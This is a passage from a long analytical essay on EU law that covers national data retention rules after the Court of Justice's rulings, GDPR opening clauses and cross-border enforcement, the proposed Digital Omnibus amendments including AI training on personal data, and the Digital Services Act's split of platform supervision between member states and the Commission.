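Once the directive was gone, member states no longer had to require data retention, but many governments assumed they could keep their own retention laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British law, the Court held that they could do so only within limits. The ePrivacy Directive still applied, so a national retention law was an exception under its Article 15 and had to respect the Charter. To fight crime, a state may not order "general and indiscriminate" retention, which covers the traffic and location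 data of all users, but it may order targeted retention, for example for people or places with some link to serious crime.

EU law required the states to have data retention from 2006, and after 2016 it prohibited the kind that the directive had required, so the states lost power both times. Governments understandably resented this, but it would be strange if they could use an exception in an EU directive to do what the Charter forbids the EU itself to do.

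### What the national security clause leaves to the states

Governments then relied on Article 4(2), under which national security is each state's "sole responsibility". The Court ruled on this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make phone companies hand over data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, concerned French and Belgian retention laws.

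The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests and decides how to protect them, but held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. Whether EU law applies depends on who handles the data. If a state's own agencies intercept communications without imposing any duty on companies, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the limits come mainly from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the state orders a phone company to store or hand over data, EU law regulates what the company does, and the state must comply with EU law.

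"Sole responsibility" does seem to mean more than a choice among options that the Court has approved. The Court's distinction also creates an odd incentive, because an agency that taps a cable itself faces less EU scrutiny than one that sends a company a formal order. But if the exemption depended on purpose alone, a government could escape review by calling any data law a security law. The text of the ePrivacy Directive also supports the Court's position. Article 15 lists national security among the grounds for an exception, which would be unnecessary if all national security measures were already outside the directive.

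EU law still lets a state do more to protect national security than to fight crime. A state may order general retention of traffic and location data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, though the state can renew it, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. But the state may not have companies pass everyone's data to its agencies, as the British law allowed.

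The limits now depend on both the type of data and the purpose, as Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) explain in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The table includes a 2024 ruling on IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection.

| Storing data on all users | For national security | For serious crime | For other crime |
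|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Yes, during a serious threat | No, only targeted storage | No |
| IP addresses of the source of a connection | Yes | Yes, for as long as strictly necessary | Only if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |
| Customers' names and similar identity data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The police can also use a "quick freeze", an order to a company not to delete data it already holds. Authorities may use stored data for a more important purpose than the original one, but not for a less important one. A state may order companies to run automated analysis on all their traffic and location data only to protect national security. Among other conditions, the analysis must be limited in time and a person must check each positive result.

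### The French government's request and the Conseil d'État's answer

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had referred *La Quadrature du Net* to the Court of Justice and now had to apply the ruling. The French government asked it not to, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded the EU's powers by taking over a matter that the treaties leave to the states. This amounted to a request for ultra vires review.

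On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused, holding that a French administrative court may not review whether the Court of Justice has respected the division of powers between the EU and its members. But because the French constitution ranks above EU law in France, the Conseil d'État said it would set aside any EU rule that left constitutional aims, such as preventing terrorism and finding offenders, without effective protection. It found this unnecessary here, because it could apply the ruling and still leave the authorities most of their existing powers.

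It accepted general retention for national security, given the terrorist threat, as long as the government regularly reassessed that threat. It gave the government six months to end the general storage of traffic and location data for other purposes. It considered targeted retention impractical, but in serious cases it allowed the police to use quick-freeze orders to reach data that companies were already storing for national security. It also required binding independent approval before the intelligence services could use the data.

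The storage of nearly everyone's data therefore continued under a different justification. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the legal scholar L. M. Landerer, who accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the national security exception. Landerer argues that the exception has become the rule because the authorities have affirmed a threat continuously since 1994. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has also accepted the French approach. The Court of Justice set a time limit but allowed renewal without setting a maximum, and a state with a real and lasting terrorist threat can fairly cite that in its defence.

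The quick-freeze arrangement is harder to defend. In April 2022, the Court of Justice held in a case arising from an Irish murder trial that police investigating serious crime may not use data stored for national security. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the French system still appears to allow such use.

### Ultra vires review and the German bond judgment

A year before the French decision, the German Constitutional Court had done what the French government wanted. Since 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) had been buying government bonds on a large scale to raise inflation. The ECB may conduct monetary policy, but economic policy remains mostly with the member states, and German complainants argued that the bank had moved into economic policy. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018.

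On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling, citing proportionality. It found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the programme's economic effects, for instance on savers and house prices. It also found that the Court of Justice had checked only for manifest errors and had largely ignored those effects. The German judges called the Court of Justice's reasoning incomprehensible and held that both the bond decisions and the ruling upholding them were ultra vires.

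The German test for this is demanding. The Court of Justice must first have had a chance to rule, the breach must be manifest, and the breach must shift power from the member states to the EU in a structurally significant way.

The German central bank had to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate. The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after Germany gave assurances that it recognised the primacy of EU law.

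The German court thought the Court of Justice had been too lenient with an EU body, while the French government thought it had been too strict with the member states. The German court also used proportionality to decide where the EU's power ended, which is normally a question of conferral. The French dispute was about how far the Charter limits a power that a state still has.

The best argument for ultra vires review is that the states conferred the EU's powers, so an EU court should not alone decide how far those powers reach. But if 27 national courts could each reject a ruling, companies and citizens could no longer tell which EU rules applied where. In practice, the Conseil d'État preserved more of the disputed national system by interpreting the Court of Justice's ruling than the German court changed by rejecting one, and it avoided an open conflict.

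### Later rulings and uneven compliance

In September 2022 the Court ruled against a German law with much shorter retention periods, four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other data. The shorter periods did not make the law acceptable, because it still covered nearly everyone.

In April 2024 the Court relaxed its position on one point. France's anti-piracy authority wanted to identify people who shared copyrighted files, which does not count as serious crime. The Court allowed general storage of IP addresses for this purpose, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data so that nobody can reconstruct a user's private life. Scholars disagree about whether the Court changed course or made an exception for one French system.

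Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who had argued for that result, proposed extending it in an opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law. Under his proposal, states could store traffic and location data generally, even to fight crime, if they separate the categories of data in the same way. He still considered the Belgian law unlawful, according to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), because it had no such separation and left companies to decide which data to keep and for how long. The judgment is pending.

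Szpunar raises a serious practical concern that companies may have to hold overlapping sets of data for different purposes, and every extra set can leak. Writing for two digital rights groups in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) reply that the Court itself caused this confusion by adding exceptions under pressure from governments. They object that Szpunar would simplify the rules by lowering the protection. The Court has always treated storage as an intrusion in itself, whether or not anyone looks at the data.

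Compliance varies widely. Belgium lost two retention laws after the rulings of 2014 and 2020. Its current law targets areas by criteria that, according to Berthélémy and Lund, cover almost the entire country. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* notes that a court in Prague held the blanket collection of communications data illegal in a case brought by a journalist. Italy's highest court, by contrast, has repeatedly accepted a system that in effect keeps some data for six years.

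Some officials say that judges at the EU Court of Justice do not understand police work. A 2023 French Senate report doubted this, because about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the Court in the main cases.

### The case for a new EU law

The Commission has been preparing a new law since 2023 and had hoped to propose one by mid-2026. In July 2026 it had still published neither a proposal nor the impact assessment. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) described the prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Also in July, the Irish justice minister still spoke of a "forthcoming proposal", according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*. On 20 November Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

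No formal subsidiarity statement therefore exists yet, but the preparations make the likely reasoning clear. National rules differ, some states have none, and telecom companies complain of costs and legal uncertainty. On Ćapeta's approach, differences alone would not be enough to justify EU legislation. A stronger argument is that investigations cross borders. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one state to order a provider in another to hand over data. Such an order is useless if the provider has already deleted the data, and a French investigator cannot change Austrian storage rules.

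That argument hardly applies to a crime whose suspect, victim and phone company are all in one country. Jean-Paul Garraud, a member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission what an EU system would add to national laws, according to the Russian news report *В ЕС обеспокоились возможностью тотальной слежки* (Lenta.ru, 2026). EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the e-Evidence rules and the data that companies already keep for business reasons are enough.

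There is little evidence that general retention is necessary. For a Commission study in 2020, police forces could not provide reliable figures on how often such data had decided a case. An academic study published in 2026 covered 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that crime fell a year or more after a retention law took effect. This appeared to be due to deterrence rather than more arrests. If so, the laws reduce crime by making people feel watched, an effect that critics object to.

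Any new law would have to satisfy the Charter, so the EU legislature cannot simply overrule the Court, but it could narrow the reach of EU law. The 15 governments that answered a Council survey in 2025 agreed that national security should stay outside EU law. To achieve that, they would need to amend the ePrivacy Directive and other data laws, perhaps by adding an exemption like the one in the AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights could still review national surveillance, and some scholars think the Court of Justice could too, under the treaty rules on free movement.

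Many governments would prefer a directive with minimum rules. Some want the retention period to be a minimum, so that they could keep data longer, as Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* reported. Companies would then face different periods in different countries, which is the problem they want the EU to solve.

Minimum harmonisation would also affect the states unequally. France and Italy could require more than the EU minimum, within the limits of the Charter. Austria, Slovenia, Romania and the Netherlands have no general retention duty for criminal investigations and would have to introduce one, although the Dutch government now wants an EU law. Germany has had no working retention duty since 2010. Its government has proposed storing IP addresses for three months, and in mid-November 2026 Piratenpartei Deutschland was still urging the German parliament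 to reject the bill (*Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). An EU minimum could take that decision away from the German parliament.

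## The General Data Protection Regulation: one law, many national regulators

The ePrivacy Directive covers electronic communications, and since May 2018 the GDPR has covered most other personal data, from hospital files to customer lists. The GDPR replaced separate national laws with a single text, but national authorities enforce it and national parliaments can still vary dozens of its rules. The Commission now wants to amend it to improve legal certainty, but critics argue that the central part of the plan would make the law less certain.

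### Why the Commission proposed a regulation in 2012

The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that it harmonised national laws more or less completely, but those laws still differed a good deal. Some states made companies register most of their databases with the national authority, while others exempted them. Some authorities could impose heavy fines and others could impose none. A retailer with shops in ten countries might have had to satisfy ten authorities about one customer list.

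In January 2012 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation. It claimed that a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. The British government expected a net cost to the United Kingdom, then still a member state, of £100 million to £360 million a year. The Commission's figure covered the cost of dealing with different national laws, which firms operating in only one country did not have. The British figure also included the cost of new duties, such as assessing risky projects in advance, which would apply to those firms too.

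The 1995 directive was based on what is now Article 114, but the GDPR is based on Article 16, which requires the Parliament and the Council to make rules on the protection and free movement of personal data. The EU therefore did not have to meet the conditions that the tobacco ruling set for using Article 114.

Article 16 covers state bodies only when their activities fall within the scope of EU law, but the Court reads the exception for other activities narrowly. In January 2024 it held that the GDPR applied to a committee of inquiry of the Austrian parliament, which had published the name of a witness who wanted to remain anonymous. The committee was investigating Austria's domestic intelligence service, but the Court found that this did not make the committee's own work a national security activity.

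### Five reasoned opinions and a compromise

Five parliaments or chambers sent reasoned opinions against the 2012 proposal: the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the German Bundesrat, the French Senate, the Italian Chamber of Deputies and the Swedish parliament. Together they had six votes, far short of the 18 needed for a yellow card.

The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the regulation would displace nearly all national data protection law, even for public bodies whose work never crosses a border. The French Senate disliked the plan to put one national authority in charge of each company, because a French user's complaint about a firm based in Dublin would go to an Irish regulator. Critics also objected to the Commission's own role, because its draft let it add binding detail later, through delegated acts, in 26 places.

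Only some of these objections were about subsidiarity. Whether the Commission or the legislature should settle the details concerns the balance of power within the EU, and whether a directive would have been enough is a question of proportionality. The complaint about domestic public bodies came closest to the subsidiarity test in Article 5(3), since a state can presumably regulate its own tax offices.

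The Commission kept its draft, which had received too few opposing votes to require a review. It argued that personal data cross borders in growing volumes, that everyone in the EU has the same right to data protection under the Charter, and that states acting alone cannot guarantee the same level of protection everywhere. This argument is convincing for an online shop, but for a village school's attendance list it depends almost entirely on the Charter, which cannot extend the EU's powers.

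The objectors got much of what they wanted anyway, because governments raised similar concerns in the Council over the next four years. The final text lets states adapt the rules for public bodies and keeps only two of the 26 proposed Commission powers to adopt delegated acts. The authority in a company's home country still leads, but it no longer decides alone. The final text also drops the Commission's proposed power to suspend a national authority's draft decision. Parliament and the Council adopted the GDPR in April 2016, with only Austria voting against it in the Council.

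### The clauses that let states differ

The GDPR is a regulation with full harmonisation, but several dozen "opening clauses" let states set some rules of their own. The main ones are:

| Subject | What a state may decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Children online | The age, from 13 to 16, at which a child can consent to the use of data by an online service | Belgium chose 13, Italy 14, France 15 and Ireland 16 |
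| Employment | More specific rules on workers' data, by law or collective agreement | Germany has its own provisions |
| Public bodies | More specific rules on what authorities may do with data, and for how long | All states have such laws, for example on taxes and schools |
| Fines on public bodies | Whether authorities can be fined, and how much | Germany exempts them; Ireland has a limit of €1 million |
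| Health, genetic and biometric data | Further conditions and limits | Rules on genetic testing |
| Journalism and official documents | How to reconcile data protection with free expression and public access | Sweden gives its constitutional press freedom precedence |

The Court limits how member states can use these clauses. During the pandemic, schools in the German state of Hesse streamed lessons by video. A teachers' staff council argued that each teacher had to consent, but Hesse relied on its own law on employment data. In March 2023 the Court held that a national rule on workers' data must add something specific, such as safeguards suited to the workplace. National courts must disregard a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions, unless another clause covers it.

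The clauses made the law less uniform than promised, but most do little harm to the internal market because they concern schools, tax offices, employers and newspapers, which work mainly within one country. Letting each country set the age at which children can consent to data processing is much harder to defend. An app with users in all 27 states has to find out where each child lives and apply the right age, and the GDPR has no general rule on which country's law applies when national versions conflict. Governments kept this choice even though the Commission had used such cross-border services to justify the regulation.

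### How a cross-border complaint works

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the country's data protection authority on behalf of a Facebook user. Noyb argued that Facebook had forced users to accept new terms and then treated personalised advertising as part of the contract, so that it did not need their consent.

Because Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin, the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. The Austrian authority and those of other countries whose residents used Facebook were "concerned" authorities. The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object.

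The Irish draft came in October 2021. It accepted that Facebook could rely on the contract and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for failing to explain this clearly to users. Ten of the 47 concerned authorities objected to parts of the draft other than the fine. (There are more authorities than states because Germany has one for each of its regions, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also take part.)

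If a lead authority does not accept the objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The Commission attends without a vote. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach that in time, and its decision binds the lead authority.

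In December 2022 the board decided that Facebook could not rely on the contract and that the Irish authority had to raise the fine. The Irish authority then issued the final decision in its own name, with a fine of €210 million. The case had taken more than four and a half years. If the authorities had rejected the complaint, the Austrian authority would have issued the decision so that the user could challenge it in an Austrian court.

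The board also told the Irish authority to open a new investigation into Facebook's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, but the General Court sided with the board in January 2025. A national regulator can therefore lose control of both the scope and the result of its own investigation, though mainly to its counterparts in other states rather than to the Commission.

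### What the fines show

In its second report on the GDPR, of July 2024, the Commission counted more than 6,680 fines since 2018, worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion and Luxembourg for €746 million. Germany had imposed the most fines, with more than 2,100, followed by Spain with nearly 1,600, while Finland had imposed 20.

The figures for 2024 are just as lopsided. The law firm DLA Piper put total fines in Europe at about €1.2 billion. Ireland imposed €652 million of this in only a few decisions, including fines of €310 million on LinkedIn and €251 million and €91 million on Facebook's owner, Meta. The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million. Spain imposed around €35 million across hundreds of cases. France reported €55 million, but €50 million of that was a single fine on the phone company Orange under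 privacy rules other than the GDPR.

Critics conclude that the system is not centralised enough. A company can choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters, and the host state, which sets the regulator's budget, could lose jobs and tax revenue if the company leaves. Facebook's case supports this argument, as does the €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 for sending data to the United States, the largest known GDPR fine from these years. The Irish authority had not wanted to impose any fine, but the European Data Protection Board ordered it to.

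The other view is that national control is worth some unevenness in enforcement. The table of fines largely reflects where companies have their headquarters, which is why Ireland tops it. The great majority of complaints are about employers, landlords or clinics, where it matters that national authorities know the local language, courts and administration. The treaties also require data protection authorities to be independent, and a regulator inside the Commission, which proposes laws and negotiates with governments, would struggle to meet that requirement. Other national authorities can object if they think the lead authority is too lenient, and in the Meta cases their objections succeeded.

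Fine totals cannot show whether a national authority is lenient, because one large case can outweigh a decade of small ones, and an authority that persuades companies to change without a fine appears inactive. The procedural record is better evidence. It shows that the European Data Protection Board can correct a lenient draft decision, but only at the end of a case, after the company has continued the disputed practice for years. Delay is therefore a better-founded complaint than leniency, and faster procedures could address it without a central regulator.

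In July 2023 the Commission proposed common procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. The Irish parliament's justice committee wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen with concerns about plans to reform the law, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas Justice Committee raises concerns over plans to reform key data protection laws*. The EU adopted the procedural rules in November 2025, and they will apply from April 2027.

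The regulation on GDPR enforcement procedures sets the same requirements for an admissible complaint in every member state, and gives both the complainant and the company a right to comment on preliminary findings. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues early, so that the other authorities can disagree before it has written a full draft decision. The Irish authority took more than three years to produce its draft decision on Facebook. Under the regulation, an investigation should take no more than 15 months, or 12 in simple cases, with up to 12 extra months for the most complex.

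The new regulation leaves enforcement with the national authorities, but the states lose some of their freedom to decide how those authorities conduct a case. These procedures differ from country to country and are usually a matter of national administrative law.

### The Digital Omnibus and the meaning of "personal data"

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, COM(2025) 837, which would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other laws. A separate proposal would amend the AI Act. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, the Commission presented the package as a way to cut administrative burdens and improve legal certainty for businesses.

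Its most disputed change concerns the definition of personal data, which decides whether the GDPR applies at all. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key, and send the records to a research company. The hospital can still tell who each patient is from these "pseudonymised" data, but the company may not be able to. The question is whether the company has to follow the GDPR.

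The Court gave a partial answer in September 2025. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names. The Court held that whether such data are personal depends on whether the holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people. But the agency, which had the key to the codes, should have judged this from its own position and told people in advance that it might pass on their comments.

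The Commission proposed to write this approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. It would also not become personal data for that company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. Under the proposal, the Commission could also adopt implementing acts with criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain holders.

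The argument for the change is that a company should be able to tell whether the law applies by reading it. At present the company in the example has to piece the answer together from judgments, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to treat everything as personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on a law and economics blog, criticises data protection authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything". Its authors had warned that, without institutional reform, the same authorities would read any new exemption just as narrowly.

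Critics reply that the new definition would make the law less certain. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) considers it a "questionable reading of recent case law" that would create major legal uncertainty. The board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed it in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). noyb's *Digital Omnibus Report V3* also finds several conflicts with the Charter.

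The critics' best point is that the Commission's text seems to contradict a 2023 ruling about vehicle identification numbers. The Court held that data can be personal for a company that passes them to someone who can identify the owner. If the text does contradict that ruling, it would change the law even though the Commission presents it as a clarification, and companies would have to wait for the Court to decide whether the change is compatible with the Charter.

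The same file could be personal data at the hospital but not at the research company, and could become personal data there next year if the company buys another database. So a patient would also find it hard to know whom to ask for a copy or a correction.

However, much of this uncertainty comes from the Court's own judgment, which already makes the answer depend on who holds the data. Keeping the old definition would not remove that uncertainty. The choice is who should work out the details: the legislature in the definition, the Commission in implementing acts, or the authorities and courts case by case.

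### Training AI on personal data

The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c on AI. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Article 88c would have confirmed that developing and operating AI can be such an interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. A further exception would have covered some sensitive data, such as health data, that remain in the training data despite efforts to keep them out.

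Companies already relied on legitimate interest for this purpose, and the board accepted in December 2024 that they could do so in some cases. The new article would have given them a clearer text but kept the balancing test. It would also have made an exception where national law explicitly requires consent, adding another opening clause. A company training one model on data from across the EU might have needed consent in some member states but not others.

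A presumption in favour of AI could still shift the balance in practice against individuals, who rarely know that a model contains their data and so have little chance to object. In November 2026 Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the wider proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, had used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The Commission had made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment.

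### The opinions of national parliaments

National parliaments have little basis for objecting to this proposal on subsidiarity grounds, since only the EU can amend its own regulation. The opinions that reached the Council are mostly about the proposal's content.

The Czech Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) rejects the new definition because it "does not contribute to legal certainty" and may leave a gap in people's protection. The senators also expect disputes over other vague changes, such as new limits on the right to see one's own data. They support much of the rest, especially the changes to the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products.

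In an opinion with the same title (2026), the EU affairs committee of the Polish Senate feared legal uncertainty if the EU discarded the interpretation that the authorities and the Court had developed. It objected that the Commission had not assessed the effects on fundamental rights. It also asked the EU to respect "the sovereignty of Member States", particularly in cybersecurity, but did not argue that the proposal breached subsidiarity.

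Romania's contribution drew little attention at home. According to the record of the Romanian Senate's sitting, a majority of the EU affairs committee members present recommended an opinion, and the other committees consulted had no comments. No senator spoke on the item before the presiding senator closed the debate. The Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) reached the Council on 30 March.

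The Irish parliament's opinion, under the same title, followed on 7 May (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2026). Six weeks earlier, its justice committee had heard from two researchers at Dublin City University. Their *Opening Statement on the Digital Omnibus Package* (Lokot and Culloty, 2026) called the package "a significant weakening of safeguards" for the public. Ireland has an unusual stake in the outcome because its data protection authority would have to apply the new definition to most of the large American platforms.

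The Council registered all four documents as "opinions", including the one the Polish Senate sent as part of the political dialogue rather than as a reasoned opinion. The titles mention subsidiarity, but that alone does not show that a parliament found a breach.

### Where the negotiations stand

The governments in the Council rejected much of the plan within a few months. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the existing definition as the Court interprets it, and Poland remained open to another solution that left the definition unchanged. In April the governments also opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

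They later moved back towards the Commission on AI. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the position the Council adopted on 21 October would let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, under the GDPR's existing Article 6 and with a right to object. The Council's text also contains new safeguards for using sensitive data in training. In *AI* (2026), noyb called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

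On pseudonymised data, the Council kept the definition but added rules for judging whether someone is identifiable. In an earlier Council paper, this idea takes the form of a new Article 29a, which would move part of the GDPR's preamble into the binding text and require the board to give an opinion on pseudonymisation. Under its own proposal, the Commission would have settled such questions itself. The Council would give more of this work to the national authorities acting together, which Truth on the Market blames for the GDPR's reach.

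The Council also moved power back to the states on security incidents. The Commission wanted a single EU portal where a company could report a cyberattack or data leak once, for the purposes of several laws. The governments prefer a portal in each state, with common rules for cross-border incidents. According to Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification*, McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, criticised them for abandoning the single portal and for weakening the GDPR changes. His criticism seems fair from the perspective of a company that operates in many states, because the EU can plausibly run a reporting portal better than 27 governments can. But the states' cybersecurity agencies have to respond to the reports, and some reports may reveal weaknesses that a government considers a matter of national security.

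Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl cites German government circles who wanted the Commission to assess the effects first. Germany also objected to details of the rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. The Council had already rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their tracking choices once, in their browser, after Germany and France warned of harm to European businesses.

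The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects a position in February 2027, after which Parliament, Council and Commission can begin to negotiate the final text. Until then, the current definition and the Court's 2025 judgment on it apply.

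## The Digital Services Act and national rules for online platforms

Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator handles the cases against most large American platforms. When the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, it put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms instead. The DSA sets out what online services must do about illegal content, dangerous products and risks to children. It also ended most of member states' power to impose such duties themselves. Several governments now want to keep children off social media, but EU law lets them require very little of a platform based in another member state.

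### Who supervises which platform

The DSA rests on Article 114 and has applied in full since February 2024. It fully harmonises the duties of online platforms, except where it expressly allows national additions. Each state still decides, within EU law, which content is illegal. Germany can make Holocaust denial a crime, for example, but it cannot set its own deadline for platforms to remove it.

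The platform's size determines who enforces the duties:

| | Platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Platforms with at least 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| General duties, such as handling complaints and protecting minors | The regulator in the platform's home state | The Commission, or the home state's regulator if the Commission has not opened a case on the same breach |
| Special duties, such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits | Do not apply | The Commission alone |

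The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. A regulator in a state where a platform merely has users can ask the home regulator or the Commission to act, but it cannot fine the platform under the DSA itself.

The Commission's 2020 proposal allowed it to step in only after the home state's regulator had tried to end a breach. In November 2021 the governments in the Council agreed to give the Commission sole power to enforce the special duties of very large platforms, partly because GDPR cases in Dublin had been slow. Ireland gave up the most enforcement power. France and Poland host few large platforms and would have had almost no enforcement power under a pure home-state system, so they mainly lost the power to legislate for platforms.

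### Zalando, Amazon, Meta and TikTok in court

The Commission designates each platform that reaches the threshold, and the special duties then apply to it. Zalando, an online fashion retailer based in Berlin, challenged its April 2023 designation in the General Court.

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, but only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. It had about 83 million monthly users and estimated, from the other sellers' share of its sales, that only about 31 million of them counted. The General Court dismissed Zalando's case on 3 September 2025 (T-348/23). It held that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not show which of them had seen other sellers' offers. The Court also rejected Zalando's arguments that the threshold rules were too vague (legal certainty) and that the duties were excessive for a shop like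 Zalando (proportionality).

The result seems numerically right. Someone who buys a coat from Zalando's own stock has probably scrolled past other sellers' coats first, so a share of sales is a poor measure of how many people saw those sellers' products. But a company with poor data on its users now risks having the Commission count them all. Zalando said it would appeal.

Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act itself, arguing that online shops do not create the risks to society that social networks do, and that the special duties therefore breached its Charter rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equal treatment. It particularly objected to publishing an archive of its advertisements and to offering customers recommendations that do not depend on profiling. On 19 November 2025 the General Court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's rights but found the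 interference justified (T-367/23). The court held that the legislature had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with more than 45 million users might spread illegal products on a large scale. Amazon said it would appeal.

Meta and TikTok won a narrower challenge, over the yearly fee that designated platforms pay the Commission for their supervision. The fee can be up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, and each company's share depends partly on its number of users. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions for 2023. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled those decisions because the method belonged in a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block (T-55/24 and T-58/24). The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay itself, and it kept the decisions in effect for a limited time so that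 the Commission could adopt the method by delegated act.

None of these cases was about the powers of member states. A platform has little reason to plead subsidiarity against the DSA, because if it won, it might face 27 national laws instead.

### The national laws that came first

Several member states passed their own laws on illegal online content before the Digital Services Act. From 2017 Germany required social networks with at least two million users in the country to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. France passed a law with a similar deadline in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck down the main provisions before they took effect, because they would have led platforms to remove lawful speech. Austria's law followed in 2021.

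This gave the Commission a better argument for EU action than it had for the roaming caps, where the Court relied on national laws that it only expected to be passed. A small video site could not realistically run a different complaints system for each country. The statement on subsidiarity in the DSA's preamble is much weaker, because it uses the circular argument about harmonisation that Ćapeta criticises.

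Another, more practical argument is that a state cannot effectively regulate a platform based in another state. This is true, but largely because of the country-of-origin principle in an earlier EU law, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under this principle, an online service has to follow only the rules of the state where its provider is established. The need for the DSA therefore came partly from a limit that the EU had placed on the states. The EU could have relaxed that limit instead. Austria would then have kept more power, but a platform in Dublin would have had to follow Austrian law as well as the laws of the other 26 member states.

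### Austria's law and the country-of-origin principle

The Austrian law covered large communication platforms wherever they were based. They had to set up a procedure for reporting illegal content, remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, publish regular reports and appoint a representative whom the authorities could reach. The maximum fine was €10 million. In 2021 the media regulator KommAustria declared that the law applied to Google, Meta and TikTok, which all provide their European services from Ireland. The companies contested this in the Austrian courts, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

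The e-Commerce Directive allows exceptions to the country-of-origin principle. A state may act against "a given" online service from another member state if that service harms, or seriously threatens, an interest such as public policy or consumer protection. The measure must be proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the state must first ask the home state to act, and then notify both the home state and the Commission of its intended measure.

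In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), decided on 9 November 2023, the Court held that a general law for a whole category of services could not qualify as such a measure. The directive refers to a given service, which suggests a particular one. Austria also could not sensibly ask Ireland to act against a provider before knowing which providers the law would cover. If each state could regulate foreign platforms by general law, providers would have to follow the rules of every country they served, which the directive was meant to prevent.

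Austria had a reasonable point. Hate speech is a problem on all large platforms, and a general law passed by a parliament is more predictable and faster than a series of orders against individual companies. A regulator that has to approach the Irish authorities separately about each platform will always be behind. The Court's reading nevertheless fits the directive much better, because an exception that allowed general laws would have left almost nothing of the principle.

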